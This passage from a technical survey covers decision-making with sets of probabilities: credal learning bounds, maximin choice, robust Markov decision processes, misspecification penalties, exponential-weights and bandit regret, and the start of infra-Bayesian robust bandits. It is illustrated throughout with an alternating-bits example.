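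Caprio and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then corrupted the test images. As Gaussian noise increased from low to high, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.066 to 0.102 and their measure of epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.145 to 0.176. In an ordinary ensemble, which averages the networks, the aleatoric measure fell from 0.065 to 0.055, which they regard as an error. Their own aleatoric measure is also open to question, because it rose to 0.142 when the networks were given handwritten digits instead of photographs. The networks had not been trained on digits, so the added uncertainty should have been epistemic.

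The second test was to predict the paths of simulated racing cars. The credal method's nominal 90% regions contained the whole future path in 91.4% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the ensemble's. The credal regions are larger by construction, so higher coverage is expected, and a fair comparison would also consider the size of the regions.

In a third test, a controller used the predictions to choose insulin doses for simulated diabetic patients. The networks had trained on patients who did not eat, but the test patients ate meals that the controller did not know about. Networks trained from different random seeds reduced the time at dangerous blood-sugar levels by 2.3% to 5.2% relative to the ensemble. With different architectures, the results improved by 0.5%, worsened by 3.8% and improved by 4.4% at the three confidence levels. The networks in the image and racing tests also differed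 only in their seeds. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about sets of likelihoods, the part of the method that addresses misspecification.

Caprio and colleagues prove that the credal set is never farther from the true distribution than any one of its members. This follows because they define the distance to a set as the distance to its nearest point. The result does not identify which member is nearest or show that a cautious decision over the whole set will be better.

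*Credal Learning Theory* starts from several training sets instead of several priors. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, suppose that each training set comes from a different distribution, as when hospitals serve different patients. The learner fits a distribution to each, perhaps contaminates it by ε, and takes all mixtures of the results as its credal set. It then receives n examples from a new source and picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on them. If the new source is in the credal set and some hypothesis makes no errors at all, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate of the chosen hypothesis is at most

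(ln|B| + ln(1/δ))/n.

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, and B contains the hypotheses whose error rate exceeds this bound under at least one of the set's extreme distributions. The classical bound needs no credal set and uses the total number of hypotheses in place of |B|. Because the number of hypotheses enters each bound only through its logarithm, excluding a few lowers the bound only slightly. In a simulation with 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the new bound was 0.745 and the classical one 0.760 after 10 examples. After 100 examples, they were 0.0756 and 0.0760.

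The bound can also cover a later move to another distribution in the set if we add the set's diameter, which is the largest total variation distance between two of its members. In the same simulation, the extreme distributions were normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5, 0 and 5. Their diameter is almost 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With centres at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the diameter is about 0.08, and adding it still doubles the bound at 100 examples.

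If every hypothesis makes some errors, a similar bound on the excess error over the best hypothesis shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The simulation of this case is hard to interpret because its values for the new bound match the classical formula for the error-free case. All these results assume that the credal set contains the new distribution. Caprio and colleagues leave for future work a proof that a set built from data will contain it.

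### The alternating bits

The imprecise Dirichlet model changes the outcome for the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …. With s = 2, a learner that treats the bits as tosses of one coin has seen m ones among 2m bits before an odd round, so its interval for the probability that the next bit is 1 runs from m/(2m + 2) to (m + 2)/(2m + 2), centred on one half. Before an even round it has seen m ones among 2m + 1 bits, and the interval runs from m/(2m + 3) to (m + 2)/(2m + 3), which still contains one half but is no longer centred on it.

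If the interval extends to both sides of one half, the maximin rule gives a fair coin toss, as it did for the unknown urn, because any other mixture does worse at one end of the interval. The learner no longer acts on the tiny differences that misled the Bayesian with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, and therefore expects about 5,000 correct predictions in 10,000 rounds, twice as many as that Bayesian.

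The improvement requires that the learner can randomize and that s is at least 1. If the learner could not randomize, it would predict 0 in every even round, because that prediction has the higher lower expectation. It would then average 1/4 again, even if it could break ties at random in the odd rounds. The same happens when s is below 1, because the interval before an even round then lies entirely below one half.

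A learner cannot find the pattern just by being cautious, because every prior in the set describes a coin. It could instead keep separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, and apply the same model with s = 2 to each. After three cases in which a 1 followed a 0, the interval for the next one runs from 0.6 to 1, so the learner predicts 1. It guesses in at most the first seven rounds and is right in all the others, so its expected total over N rounds is at least N − 3.5.

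## Worst-case choice over a fixed set of possibilities

The maximin rule doesn't require any learning. A decision maker who knows only which distributions are possible can apply it once, and the lower expectation of her choice is then a floor on her expected reward. She needs no prior, so a bad prior can't mislead her. A Bayesian's expected reward is an accurate forecast only if her probabilities are right, but the floor holds as long as the true distribution is somewhere in the set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that such a lower bound is relevant to safety when a learner's models may all be wrong. (A later section describes their experiment with a trap.)

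Suppose each of two actions earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Their lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so maximin selects the second action, which earns at least 0.4 on average. The first action could still be better, since the true probabilities could be 0.7 and 0.4. If they are instead 0.3 and 0.4, no choice earns more than 0.4 on average.

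Over 10,000 rounds, the second action gives at least 4,000 expected successes. Suppose it succeeds in 780 of the first 1,000 rounds. A fixed probability of 0.4 would give about 400 successes, with a standard deviation of about 15, so someone who knew that the probability was fixed could rule out 0.4 and raise the minimum number of successes she expects from the remaining rounds. If Nature may redraw the probabilities each round, she can't raise it, because the next draw may be 0.4 whatever happened before.

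Even if the probabilities stay fixed, the floor calculated before the first round is at most 0.4 per round, because the probabilities could be 0.3 and 0.4. Learning helps only if they turn out to be better than that.

### Randomizing and the minimax theorem

Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions doesn't help here. If their success probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, a fair coin toss succeeds 35% of the time, which is worse than taking the second action. Tossing a coin does help, as it did with the unknown urn, if whatever makes one action more likely to succeed makes the other less likely to. Suppose the two probabilities always sum to 1.1. Each action's lowest possible success probability is the same as before, but a fair coin toss succeeds with probability 0.55 whatever the two probabilities are.

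No strategy has a floor above 0.55 in the linked case, because Nature can set both probabilities to 0.55. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For finitely many actions and outcomes and a credal set K,

max over x of min over P in K of E[reward] = min over P in K of max over x of E[reward],

where x is a randomized choice among the actions. The left side is the most that the decision maker can guarantee if she chooses before she knows P. The right side is what she can get if Nature has to commit first and she sees its choice. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the right side can't be smaller. Without randomization it may be larger. In the linked example, someone who can't randomize secures only 0.4 by moving first, but at least 0.55 by moving second. Randomizing closes the gap.

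The game against Nature from the first section is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Kosoy points out that choice with a credal set has this structure even when there is no real opponent.

The theorem also connects maximin with Bayesian choice. K contains a least favourable distribution, under which the maximin choice maximizes expected reward. In the linked example, this distribution gives both actions a success probability of 0.55. But someone who believed it would be indifferent between the actions and might take the first, whose success probability could be as low as 0.3. The least favourable distribution also depends on the rewards, which makes it hard to regard as a belief about the world. If success with the second action earned a reward of 2 instead of 1, the success probabilities would change to 0.7 for the first action and 0.4 for the second.

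### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

A floor is attractive, but someone who ranks every option by its floor might still seem inconsistent. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, answered this objection by deriving the rule from axioms about preferences. Their options are acts, each of which gives a lottery over prizes in every possible state of the world. Mixing two acts means that, in each state, chance decides with fixed probabilities which of the two lotteries applies. The axioms are, in plain words:

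1. The person can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
2. If she prefers one act to another, she still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportions, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
3. If she ranks f above g and g above h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. If one act gives a result at least as good as another's in every state, she likes it at least as much.
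5. If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. She is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when she ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of probabilities. Her preferences determine the set uniquely.

The important change is in the second axiom. The usual independence axiom, which corresponds to Savage's sure-thing principle, requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. In the example of Ellsberg's unknown urn, with a red share between 0.3 and 0.7, the bets on red and on black were each worth $30. Mixing each of them half and half with the bet on black leaves the bet on black unchanged, but turns the bet on red into the coin toss between colours, which was worth $50. Ordinary independence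 would require the two results to be equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this requirement ignores hedging, the use of one uncertain act to offset another. Mixing both bets with a sure $40 provides no hedge, and both are then worth $35.

The theorem shows that maximin preferences can be orderly, not that people ought to have them. The fifth axiom already assumes caution, and the few people who preferred the unknown urn for both colours would reject that axiom. The set also comes from the person's preferences, not from evidence, so two people with the same information may have different sets. In another interpretation that Gilboa and Schmeidler mention, the set consists of the distributions possible in a statistical problem. Their rule is then the minimax criterion, which Wald recommended when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

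### Robust Markov decision processes

Many decisions affect which choices are available later. A Markov decision process describes such problems with a list of states, the actions available in each, and the reward and the probabilities of the next state for every action. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced each of these probability distributions with a set. The value of a state is then the largest expected total reward that a policy can guarantee from there. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

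V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r(s, a, s′) + βV(s′)],

where P(s, a) is the set for action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and β is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β.

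Suppose a machine earns 1 per period at full speed, 0.6 at half speed, and nothing once it has broken. It breaks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 per period at full speed, and exactly 0.1 at half speed. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, full speed guarantees expected discounted earnings of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 2.70, and half speed guarantees 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3.16. The robust policy is therefore to run at half speed. Someone who used the midpoint of the interval, 0.2, would value full speed at about 3.57 and choose that.

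The equation takes the worst case separately at every step. This is correct only if Nature chooses separately for each state and action, so that a choice in one place doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity, after earlier work by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. He proved that under this condition the decision maker loses nothing by using deterministic rules that depend only on the current state. Randomizing doesn't help, for the same reason as in the example with unlinked probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that it also makes no difference whether the decision maker or Nature moves first.

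Taking the worst case separately at each step can make the guaranteed value much too low. Suppose a job has two steps, each worth 1 if it succeeds, and damp weather helps one step and hinders the other. The first succeeds with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, where q is between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected total is 1 for every q. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst q for each step separately, so it gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that separate worst cases may lead to highly conservative solutions, while the problem with general uncertainty sets is intractable. They study a compromise in which the transition probabilities depend linearly on a few shared, uncertain factors.

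The floor can also depend on whether Nature must use the same probabilities every time the process returns to a state. Nilim and El Ghaoui consider fixed probabilities more natural for statistics but apparently hard to handle over a finite number of periods. They therefore let the probabilities vary, which can only lower the floor. With discounting, the difference disappears as the number of periods grows. Iyengar showed that over infinitely many periods, a policy that always uses the same rule has the same floor whether the probabilities are fixed or vary. He adds that such a policy isn't optimal when the probabilities are fixed, because it doesn't exploit what the decision maker could learn.

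The guarantee covers the expected discounted reward from every state, however Nature chooses within the sets on each visit. It fails if a set leaves out the true probabilities, or if the listed states omit something that affects what happens next. As Aryal and colleagues note, these models also typically assume that the environment doesn't depend on the policy, which rules out an environment that predicts what the decision maker will do.

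### A penalty instead of a boundary

A set has a sharp edge. Maximin gives full attention to a distribution just inside it and none to one just outside. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a different approach from control theory. Their decision maker has one reference model q. She considers every distribution p, but Nature pays a penalty for departing from q:

V = min over p of (E_p[u] + λD(p‖q)),

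where u is the utility of the outcome, D is KL divergence and λ sets the price of a departure. A small λ makes departures cheap and expresses strong fear that the model is wrong. The minimum has an explicit formula,

V = −λ ln E_q[e^(−u/λ)].

Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls is red, and nothing otherwise, with utility counted in dollars. With λ = 100, Nature lowers the probability of red from 0.5 to about 0.27. The expected payoff falls to about 27 and the penalty adds about 11, so V is about 38. V is 48.75 with λ = 1,000 and 6.9 with λ = 10.

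Because V is a minimum over all p, rearranging the definition gives a floor:

E_p[u] ≥ V − λD(p‖q) for every p.

This floor falls gradually as the truth moves away from the model. If the urn really holds 35 red balls, the divergence is about 0.046, and with λ = 100 the guaranteed value is about 33.4, compared with a true expected payoff of 35. There is no guarantee if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, because the divergence is then infinite. The proportional discount for caution grows with the stakes. With λ = 100, a $1 bet on red is valued at almost 50 cents, but a $100 bet is valued at about a quarter less than its expected value. With a lower expectation over a credal set, the proportional discount is the same at any stake.

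Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combined the penalty with a set. Their decision maker has a set Q of structured models, which she takes seriously for scientific or other substantive reasons, but she fears that none of them is correct. All other distributions are unstructured models, which serve only to test how badly things could go if the structured ones are wrong. She ranks options by

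min over p of (E_p[u] + λ min over q in Q of D(p‖q)).

When Q contains a single model, this is Hansen and Sargent's criterion. If λ is infinite, Nature can't leave Q, and the rule becomes maximin over the structured models. On this view, an ordinary maximin decision maker is averse to uncertainty about which of her models is right, but unconcerned that all of them may be wrong. For the bet on red from the unknown urn, with λ = 100, Nature lowers the red share from 0.3 to about 0.14, and the value falls from maximin's $30 to $21. The floor has the same form as before, but the divergence is measured from the nearest structured model.

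Hansen and Sargent had already proposed this formula, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues supplied axioms for it. They begin with a ranking that puts one option above another only if the first does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for that model's possible errors. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, and the criterion ranks those pairs cautiously. The axioms do not fix λ, so the decision maker has to choose it, and the answer in the example depends strongly on that choice.

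### Letting data change the set or the fear

A decision maker can use data to choose the set before applying the worst-case rule. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui both used KL divergence for this. In Iyengar's version, p̂ is the observed frequency of each next state in n trials, and the set contains every p with

D(p‖p̂) ≤ c/(2n),

where c depends on the number of possible next states and the desired confidence. For two next states and 95% confidence, c is 3.84.

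If similar machines broke down in 20 of 100 periods at full speed, the breakdown probability could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.28. Full speed then guarantees about 2.83 and half speed guarantees 3.16, so half speed is still the robust choice. With 2,000 breakdowns in 10,000 periods, the upper limit falls to 0.208 and full speed guarantees 3.48, so the robust policy switches to full speed. Finding the worst distribution in such a set requires a search over only one number, so Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness requires practically no extra computation.

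The worst-case guarantee now holds only if the set contains the truth, which should happen in about 95% of samples. If each of 100 combinations of state and action has its own set, about five of the sets should miss the truth, so the decision maker needs either a higher confidence level for each set or one set that covers all the combinations. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* takes the second approach. It uses an observed history to construct a region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over that region.

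All this assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. If the breakdown probability instead changes each period, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the learner can infer only its average from the data. The set still shrinks around that average, say 0.2, although the probability next period may be 0.3. The learner then needs to estimate the range itself, which a later section on learning an unknown credal set covers.

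Data can also change how much the decision maker fears misspecification. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studied an agent who has a prior over several models but suspects that none of them is true. The agent's concern weakens when a model explains past observations well. In the long run, the agent may maximize expected utility, follow maximin or act like Hansen and Sargent's decision maker, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence increases the concern.

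The agent's behaviour may also cycle. Suppose the agent's models explain the results of a safe action well but those of a risky action badly. Taking the safe action reduces the agent's fear that the models are wrong, which makes the risky action attractive again. The risky action's results then revive that fear, and the agent returns to the safe action. Lanzani applies the theory to cycles in monetary policy. These theoretical results describe long-run behaviour and do not guarantee a minimum reward. An agent who becomes less cautious because a model has fitted well so far has no protection if the environment then changes.

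### The alternating bits

In the running example, suppose Nature may produce any sequence of bits. A learner that can't randomize has a floor of zero, because the next bit could always be the opposite of its prediction. Guessing by a fair coin toss has a floor of 1/2, because its expected average is 1/2 on every sequence. No policy has a higher floor, because Nature could toss a fair coin for each bit, and then every policy is right half the time.

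On the actual sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the maximin learner therefore expects 5,000 correct predictions in 10,000 rounds, and it is still guessing in round 10,001. It can't exploit the pattern without giving up part of its floor. Averaged over all 2^N sequences of N bits, every policy expects exactly N/2 correct predictions, so a policy that does better than this on the alternating sequence must do worse on some other sequence. (The next section shows how small that loss can be.)

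A learner that knew in advance that every even-numbered bit is 1 could guarantee an average of 3/4 by predicting 1 for the even bits and guessing the odd ones. But if the learner's set contains every sequence, its guaranteed average for future rounds stays at 1/2 however long the pattern continues.

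## Learning to match the best fixed strategy

A learner that accepts a guarantee slightly below the maximin floor can exploit patterns without assuming that any exist. It lists strategies in advance and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence, which means keeping the best-fixed-strategy regret from the first section low. The strategies need not describe the environment correctly, and the regret guarantee requires no probability distribution over environments.

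Copying whichever strategy has done best so far can fail completely. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example that fits the alternating bits 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The learner's list contains "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", and it breaks ties in favour of 1. Before each odd round the two strategies are tied, so the learner predicts 1 and the bit is 0. Before each even round "always predict 0" is ahead by one, so the learner predicts 0 and the bit is 1. The learner is wrong in every round, although both strategies are right half the time.

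As noted in the previous section, any learner that does not randomize can be wrong in every round. One of the two constant strategies is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret after T rounds can be T/2 or more.

### Exponential weights

The solution is to randomize and to shift probability towards the better strategies gradually. Suppose there are N strategies. In round t each strategy i has a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all the losses when the round ends. In the bit problem the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Let L_t(i) be the total loss of strategy i after t rounds. In round t, the exponential-weights algorithm follows strategy i with probability

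p_t(i) = exp(−η L_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L_{t−1}(j)),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a strategy with 20 errors is about 2.7 times as likely to be followed as one with 30. Volodya Vovk, and Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, developed the method around 1990. It has the same form as Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's loss-based update, with equal prior weights.

The proof that regret stays low follows the total weight, W_t = Σ exp(−η L_t(i)), which starts at N.

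1. In round t the total weight is multiplied by Σ p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)). Because e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, this factor is at most 1 − η × (learner's expected loss) + η²/2.
2. Because ln(1 + x) ≤ x, adding up the logarithms over T rounds gives ln W_T ≤ ln N − η × (learner's expected total loss) + η²T/2.
3. The total weight is at least the weight of any one strategy k, so ln W_T ≥ −η L_T(k).

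Combining the last two inequalities and dividing by η gives

(learner's expected total loss) − L_T(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to leave bad strategies, and a large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts. Setting η = √(2 ln N/T) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most √(2T ln N).

With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 372, or about 0.04 per round. With a million strategies it is only 526. The bound holds even if Nature knows the algorithm and the current probabilities, as long as it cannot foresee the learner's random draw. If the learner does not know T, it can use a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, for which *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) gives a bound of 4√(T ln N).

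No algorithm can improve on the √T growth in general. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every learner is right half the time on average, or 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. But whichever of the two constant predictions turns out better is right about 5,040 times on average, because one bit usually comes up more often by chance.

A learner could do much better than this if one strategy on its list were guaranteed never to be wrong. It could follow the majority of the remaining strategies and delete each one that errs. Each mistake by the learner would then remove at least half of the remaining strategies, so with 1,000 strategies it would make at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence.

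### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose each strategy assigns probabilities to the possible observations and its loss is the log loss. With η = 1, the weight exp(−L_t(i)) is the likelihood of strategy i, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual observations. If the algorithm starts from prior weights instead of equal ones, its weights are the Bayesian posterior probabilities.

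The learner can now predict with the weighted average of the strategies instead of following one at random. The factor in step 1 is then the probability that this average gave to the observation, so the proof needs no approximation and the term ηT/2 disappears. The regret is at most ln N, the log-loss bound from the case for committing to a prior. Foster and Rakhlin show that averaging also gives regret of order ln N under squared loss. Averaging gives no such advantage to a learner that must predict either 0 or 1, because it cannot predict a value in between.

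With log loss, a learner may do almost as well as the best strategy even on an infinite list. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (Van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) considers a list of all coins with a fixed bias, and a prior equivalent to having already seen half a 0 and half a 1. On every sequence of T bits, the learner's total log loss exceeds the best coin's by at most ln(2√T), which is about 5.3 for 10,000 bits.

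Posterior probabilities and exponential weights share a formula but have different meanings. A posterior probability is supposed to measure how likely a hypothesis is to be true, while an exponential weight measures only how well a strategy has done so far. A strategy such as "always predict 0" is neither true nor false, so its weight can't be the probability that it is true.

### Seeing only the chosen action's reward

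In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Exp3, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, therefore estimates the loss of every action. If the learner takes action i in round t, the estimate for that action is ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i), its loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is 0. For example, an action with a loss of 0.6 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Exp3 then applies exponential weights to the estimates.

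These estimates are right on average but vary a lot, which increases the regret. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives the exponential-weights bound in a form that shows by how much. The second term is η/2 times the sum, over all rounds, of Σ p_t(i) × (loss of i)². With true losses each round adds at most 1 to this sum, but with Exp3's estimates it adds up to N on average. For N actions the regret is therefore at most

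(ln N)/η + ηTN/2,

which is √(2TN ln N) for the best η. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is 679, compared with 215 for a learner that sees every loss. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote the bound for Exp3 with a 7 in place of the 2.

Regret guarantees are also weaker when payoffs can vary arbitrarily. If each arm has a fixed payoff distribution and the best arm is clearly better than the rest, some algorithms have regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kosoy notes that no such bound exists for adversarial bandits.

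### When the environment reacts

These bounds still hold if Nature chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier actions, but they then mean much less. The benchmark evaluates another strategy on the losses that actually occurred, ignoring how Nature would have responded to that strategy. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the learner secretly follows one sequence of actions while Nature reacts to another.

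Suppose a learner plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's last move. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A learner that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Yet always cooperating has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5. Always defecting has no regret, so Exp3 would learn to defect.

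Arora and colleagues proposed a different measure. Policy regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by following the best strategy on the list from the start, with Nature responding to that strategy. The cooperator has no policy regret, and the defector has almost 2 per round. The cooperator shows that a learner with low policy regret need not have low ordinary regret, although *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) remarks that one might expect policy regret to be the stricter standard.

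No learner can have low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with a simple trap:

1. The opponent picks an action y that the learner takes in the first round with some positive probability p.
2. The first round costs nothing.
3. If the learner's first action was y, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise every action has a loss of 0.

The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1), while always taking any other action would have given zero loss. With two actions, the opponent can choose y so that p is at least one half, and the policy regret over 10,000 rounds is then at least about 5,000. The ordinary regret is zero, because within each round all actions have the same loss. The unlearnable classes in an earlier section presented the same difficulty, because one irreversible choice decided everything that followed.

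Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's response depends only on the last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of τ rounds, take one action throughout each block, and give the bandit algorithm only the average loss of the block. Earlier blocks can affect only the first m rounds of a new one. If the bandit algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

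τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3 with a suitable block length, this grows as T^(2/3). Tit-for-tat has m = 1, so a learner that uses blocks learns to cooperate with it. Over a million rounds with blocks of 100, it earns at least 2.86 points per round on average, compared with 3 for constant cooperation.

### When the list is too long or the benchmark too high

A learner that sees every loss can use a very long list, because the bound depends on the list's length N only through ln N. But if the list contains all 2^T sequences of predictions, the bound is about 1.18T, which is more than the largest possible regret. With bandit feedback, the regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of actions. Kosoy and Pathak call the situation hopeless for large finite classes and note that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite ones.

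If there are infinitely many actions, some structure has to link them. For example, if each action is a point in D dimensions and the reward is a linear function of it, there is an algorithm with regret of order D√T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the function changes arbitrarily from round to round. The traffic problem in the first section has no such structure.

Computation is another obstacle. Suppose the strategies classify points by which side of a plane they fall on. If some plane makes no errors, linear programming finds one quickly. But Amit Daniely proved in 2016, under an assumption about the hardness of certain logical formulas, that no efficient algorithm can be sure of doing appreciably better than guessing when even the best plane makes a few errors. Kosoy and Pathak cite this as one of many natural problems that are easy when a strategy on the list is perfect and intractable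 otherwise.

In problems with several steps, even unlimited computing power may not be enough. A Markov game is a game in which the actions of both players determine the rewards and the next state. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider a learner that plays K episodes of H steps each and does not see its opponent's actions. They proved that in some games every learner has regret against the best fixed policy of at least order

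min(√(2^H K), K).

Their example works like a combination lock. The learner makes one of two choices at each of H steps and earns a high reward only if every choice is right. The right combination stays the same across episodes, but the opponent relabels the states at random in each one, so the learner cannot tell partway through whether it has already made a mistake. It has to search 2^H combinations by trial and error, more than a billion when H is 30, while the best policy in hindsight uses the right one from the start.

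This difficulty arises because the learner can't see what every policy would have earned. With two states and two actions at each step, 30 steps allow N = 4^30 fixed policies, but ln N is only about 42. If the learner could see every policy's earnings, exponential weights would have regret of at most about 9√K. It would still need a weight for each policy, and Tian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the problem is computationally hard even with full information.

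The benchmark can be unreasonable if it includes policies that depend on the history of the episode. In a game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the opponent produces H random bits per episode and the learner earns 1 for guessing the last. No learner can be right more than half the time on average. But if there are fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, or about 262,000 when H is 20, most begin with a run of bits that occurs in no other episode. A policy chosen in hindsight can match each beginning to the last bit that followed it, and so be right at least three quarters of the time on average.

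Tian and colleagues therefore use a lower benchmark, the reward that a player who knew the game could guarantee against any opponent. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the exponential lower bound as a reason for using maximin regret. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, use a benchmark between the two, the reward that the player could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the ways of choosing actions that it used during the K episodes. If the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark equals the reward of the best policy in hindsight. The regret of Liu and colleagues' algorithm grows as √K against any opponent, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

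### The alternating bits

In the running example, the learner's predictions do not affect the bits, so policy regret and ordinary regret are the same. Suppose first that the list contains only the two constant predictions. On any sequence of 10,000 bits, one of them is right at least 5,000 times. The regret bound is 118, so the learner's expected number of correct predictions is at least 4,882. On the alternating sequence, it is about 4,985. Like the Bayesian with a coin model, the learner slightly favours the wrong bit in every even round, but because it randomizes, it loses only about 15 correct predictions instead of 2,500.

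Now suppose the learner adds two strategies, "0 at odd places, 1 at even places" and the reverse. With four strategies the bound rises to 167, so the learner's expected number of correct predictions is at least 4,833 on any sequence, compared with 5,000 for the maximin learner. In return, its expected number on the alternating sequence is about 9,916, and the expected fraction correct on that sequence approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

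A learner designed without this pattern in mind could list all 2^20 sequences that repeat every 20 rounds, one of which is the pattern. Its expected number of correct predictions would still be at least 9,473, but a direct implementation would have to store about a million weights.

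## Learning which credal set constrains the environment

A learner can list partial descriptions of the environment instead of strategies. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 1" describes part of a sequence and leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. The learner uses data to find out which descriptions hold, and prepares for the worst case in everything those descriptions leave open. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares this to learning that a hot stove burns. People stop touching the stove while still being very uncertain about the rest of the world.

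Levi and Walley used sets of probabilities to describe a person's beliefs. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is itself a credal set, or a rule that assigns one to each action. The theory grew out of Kosoy's research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains. Kosoy and Pathak point to related ideas in supervised learning, where some researchers let a hypothesis answer "don't know" or give a set of labels for an input instead of a single label.

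In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan asks Kosoy what a learner would lose by replacing each set with a single average distribution, as a Bayesian might prefer. She answers that this has several problems, starting with a technical one in infinite-dimensional spaces.

Averaging can also mislead the learner about the part of the world that the hypothesis does describe. Suppose every third bit is 1 and all the others are 0. The averaged version of "every third bit is 1" treats the other bits as fair coin tosses, so it gives each group of three bits a probability of 1/4. A rival hypothesis makes the other bits 0 for certain and every third bit 1 with probability 0.4, so it gives each group a probability of 0.4. Each group multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 1.6, so after 30 bits the odds have grown by a factor of about 110. A Bayesian with only these two hypotheses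 ends up predicting 0 for every third bit, which is always wrong. The credal hypothesis allows any values for the other bits, so they can't count against it.

### Robust bandits

The simplest setting for this kind of learning is the robust bandit, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit. The learner knows the possible actions and outcomes, the reward r(a, y) for action a and outcome y, and a class of credal hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns every action a credal set h(a) of distributions over outcomes. One of them, h\*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each round has four steps:

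1. The learner picks an action a.
2. Nature picks a distribution P from h\*(a), perhaps in response to everything that has happened so far.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from P, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(a, y).

The worst-case value of an action under hypothesis h, and the value of the best action, are

v_h(a) = min over P in h(a) of E_P[r(a, y)] and V_h = max over a of v_h(a).

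Over N rounds, the maximin regret from the first section is N × V_h\* minus the smallest expected total reward that the learner's policy can earn while Nature stays inside the true sets. If Nature's choices are less adverse than this worst case, the learner may earn more than N × V_h\*.

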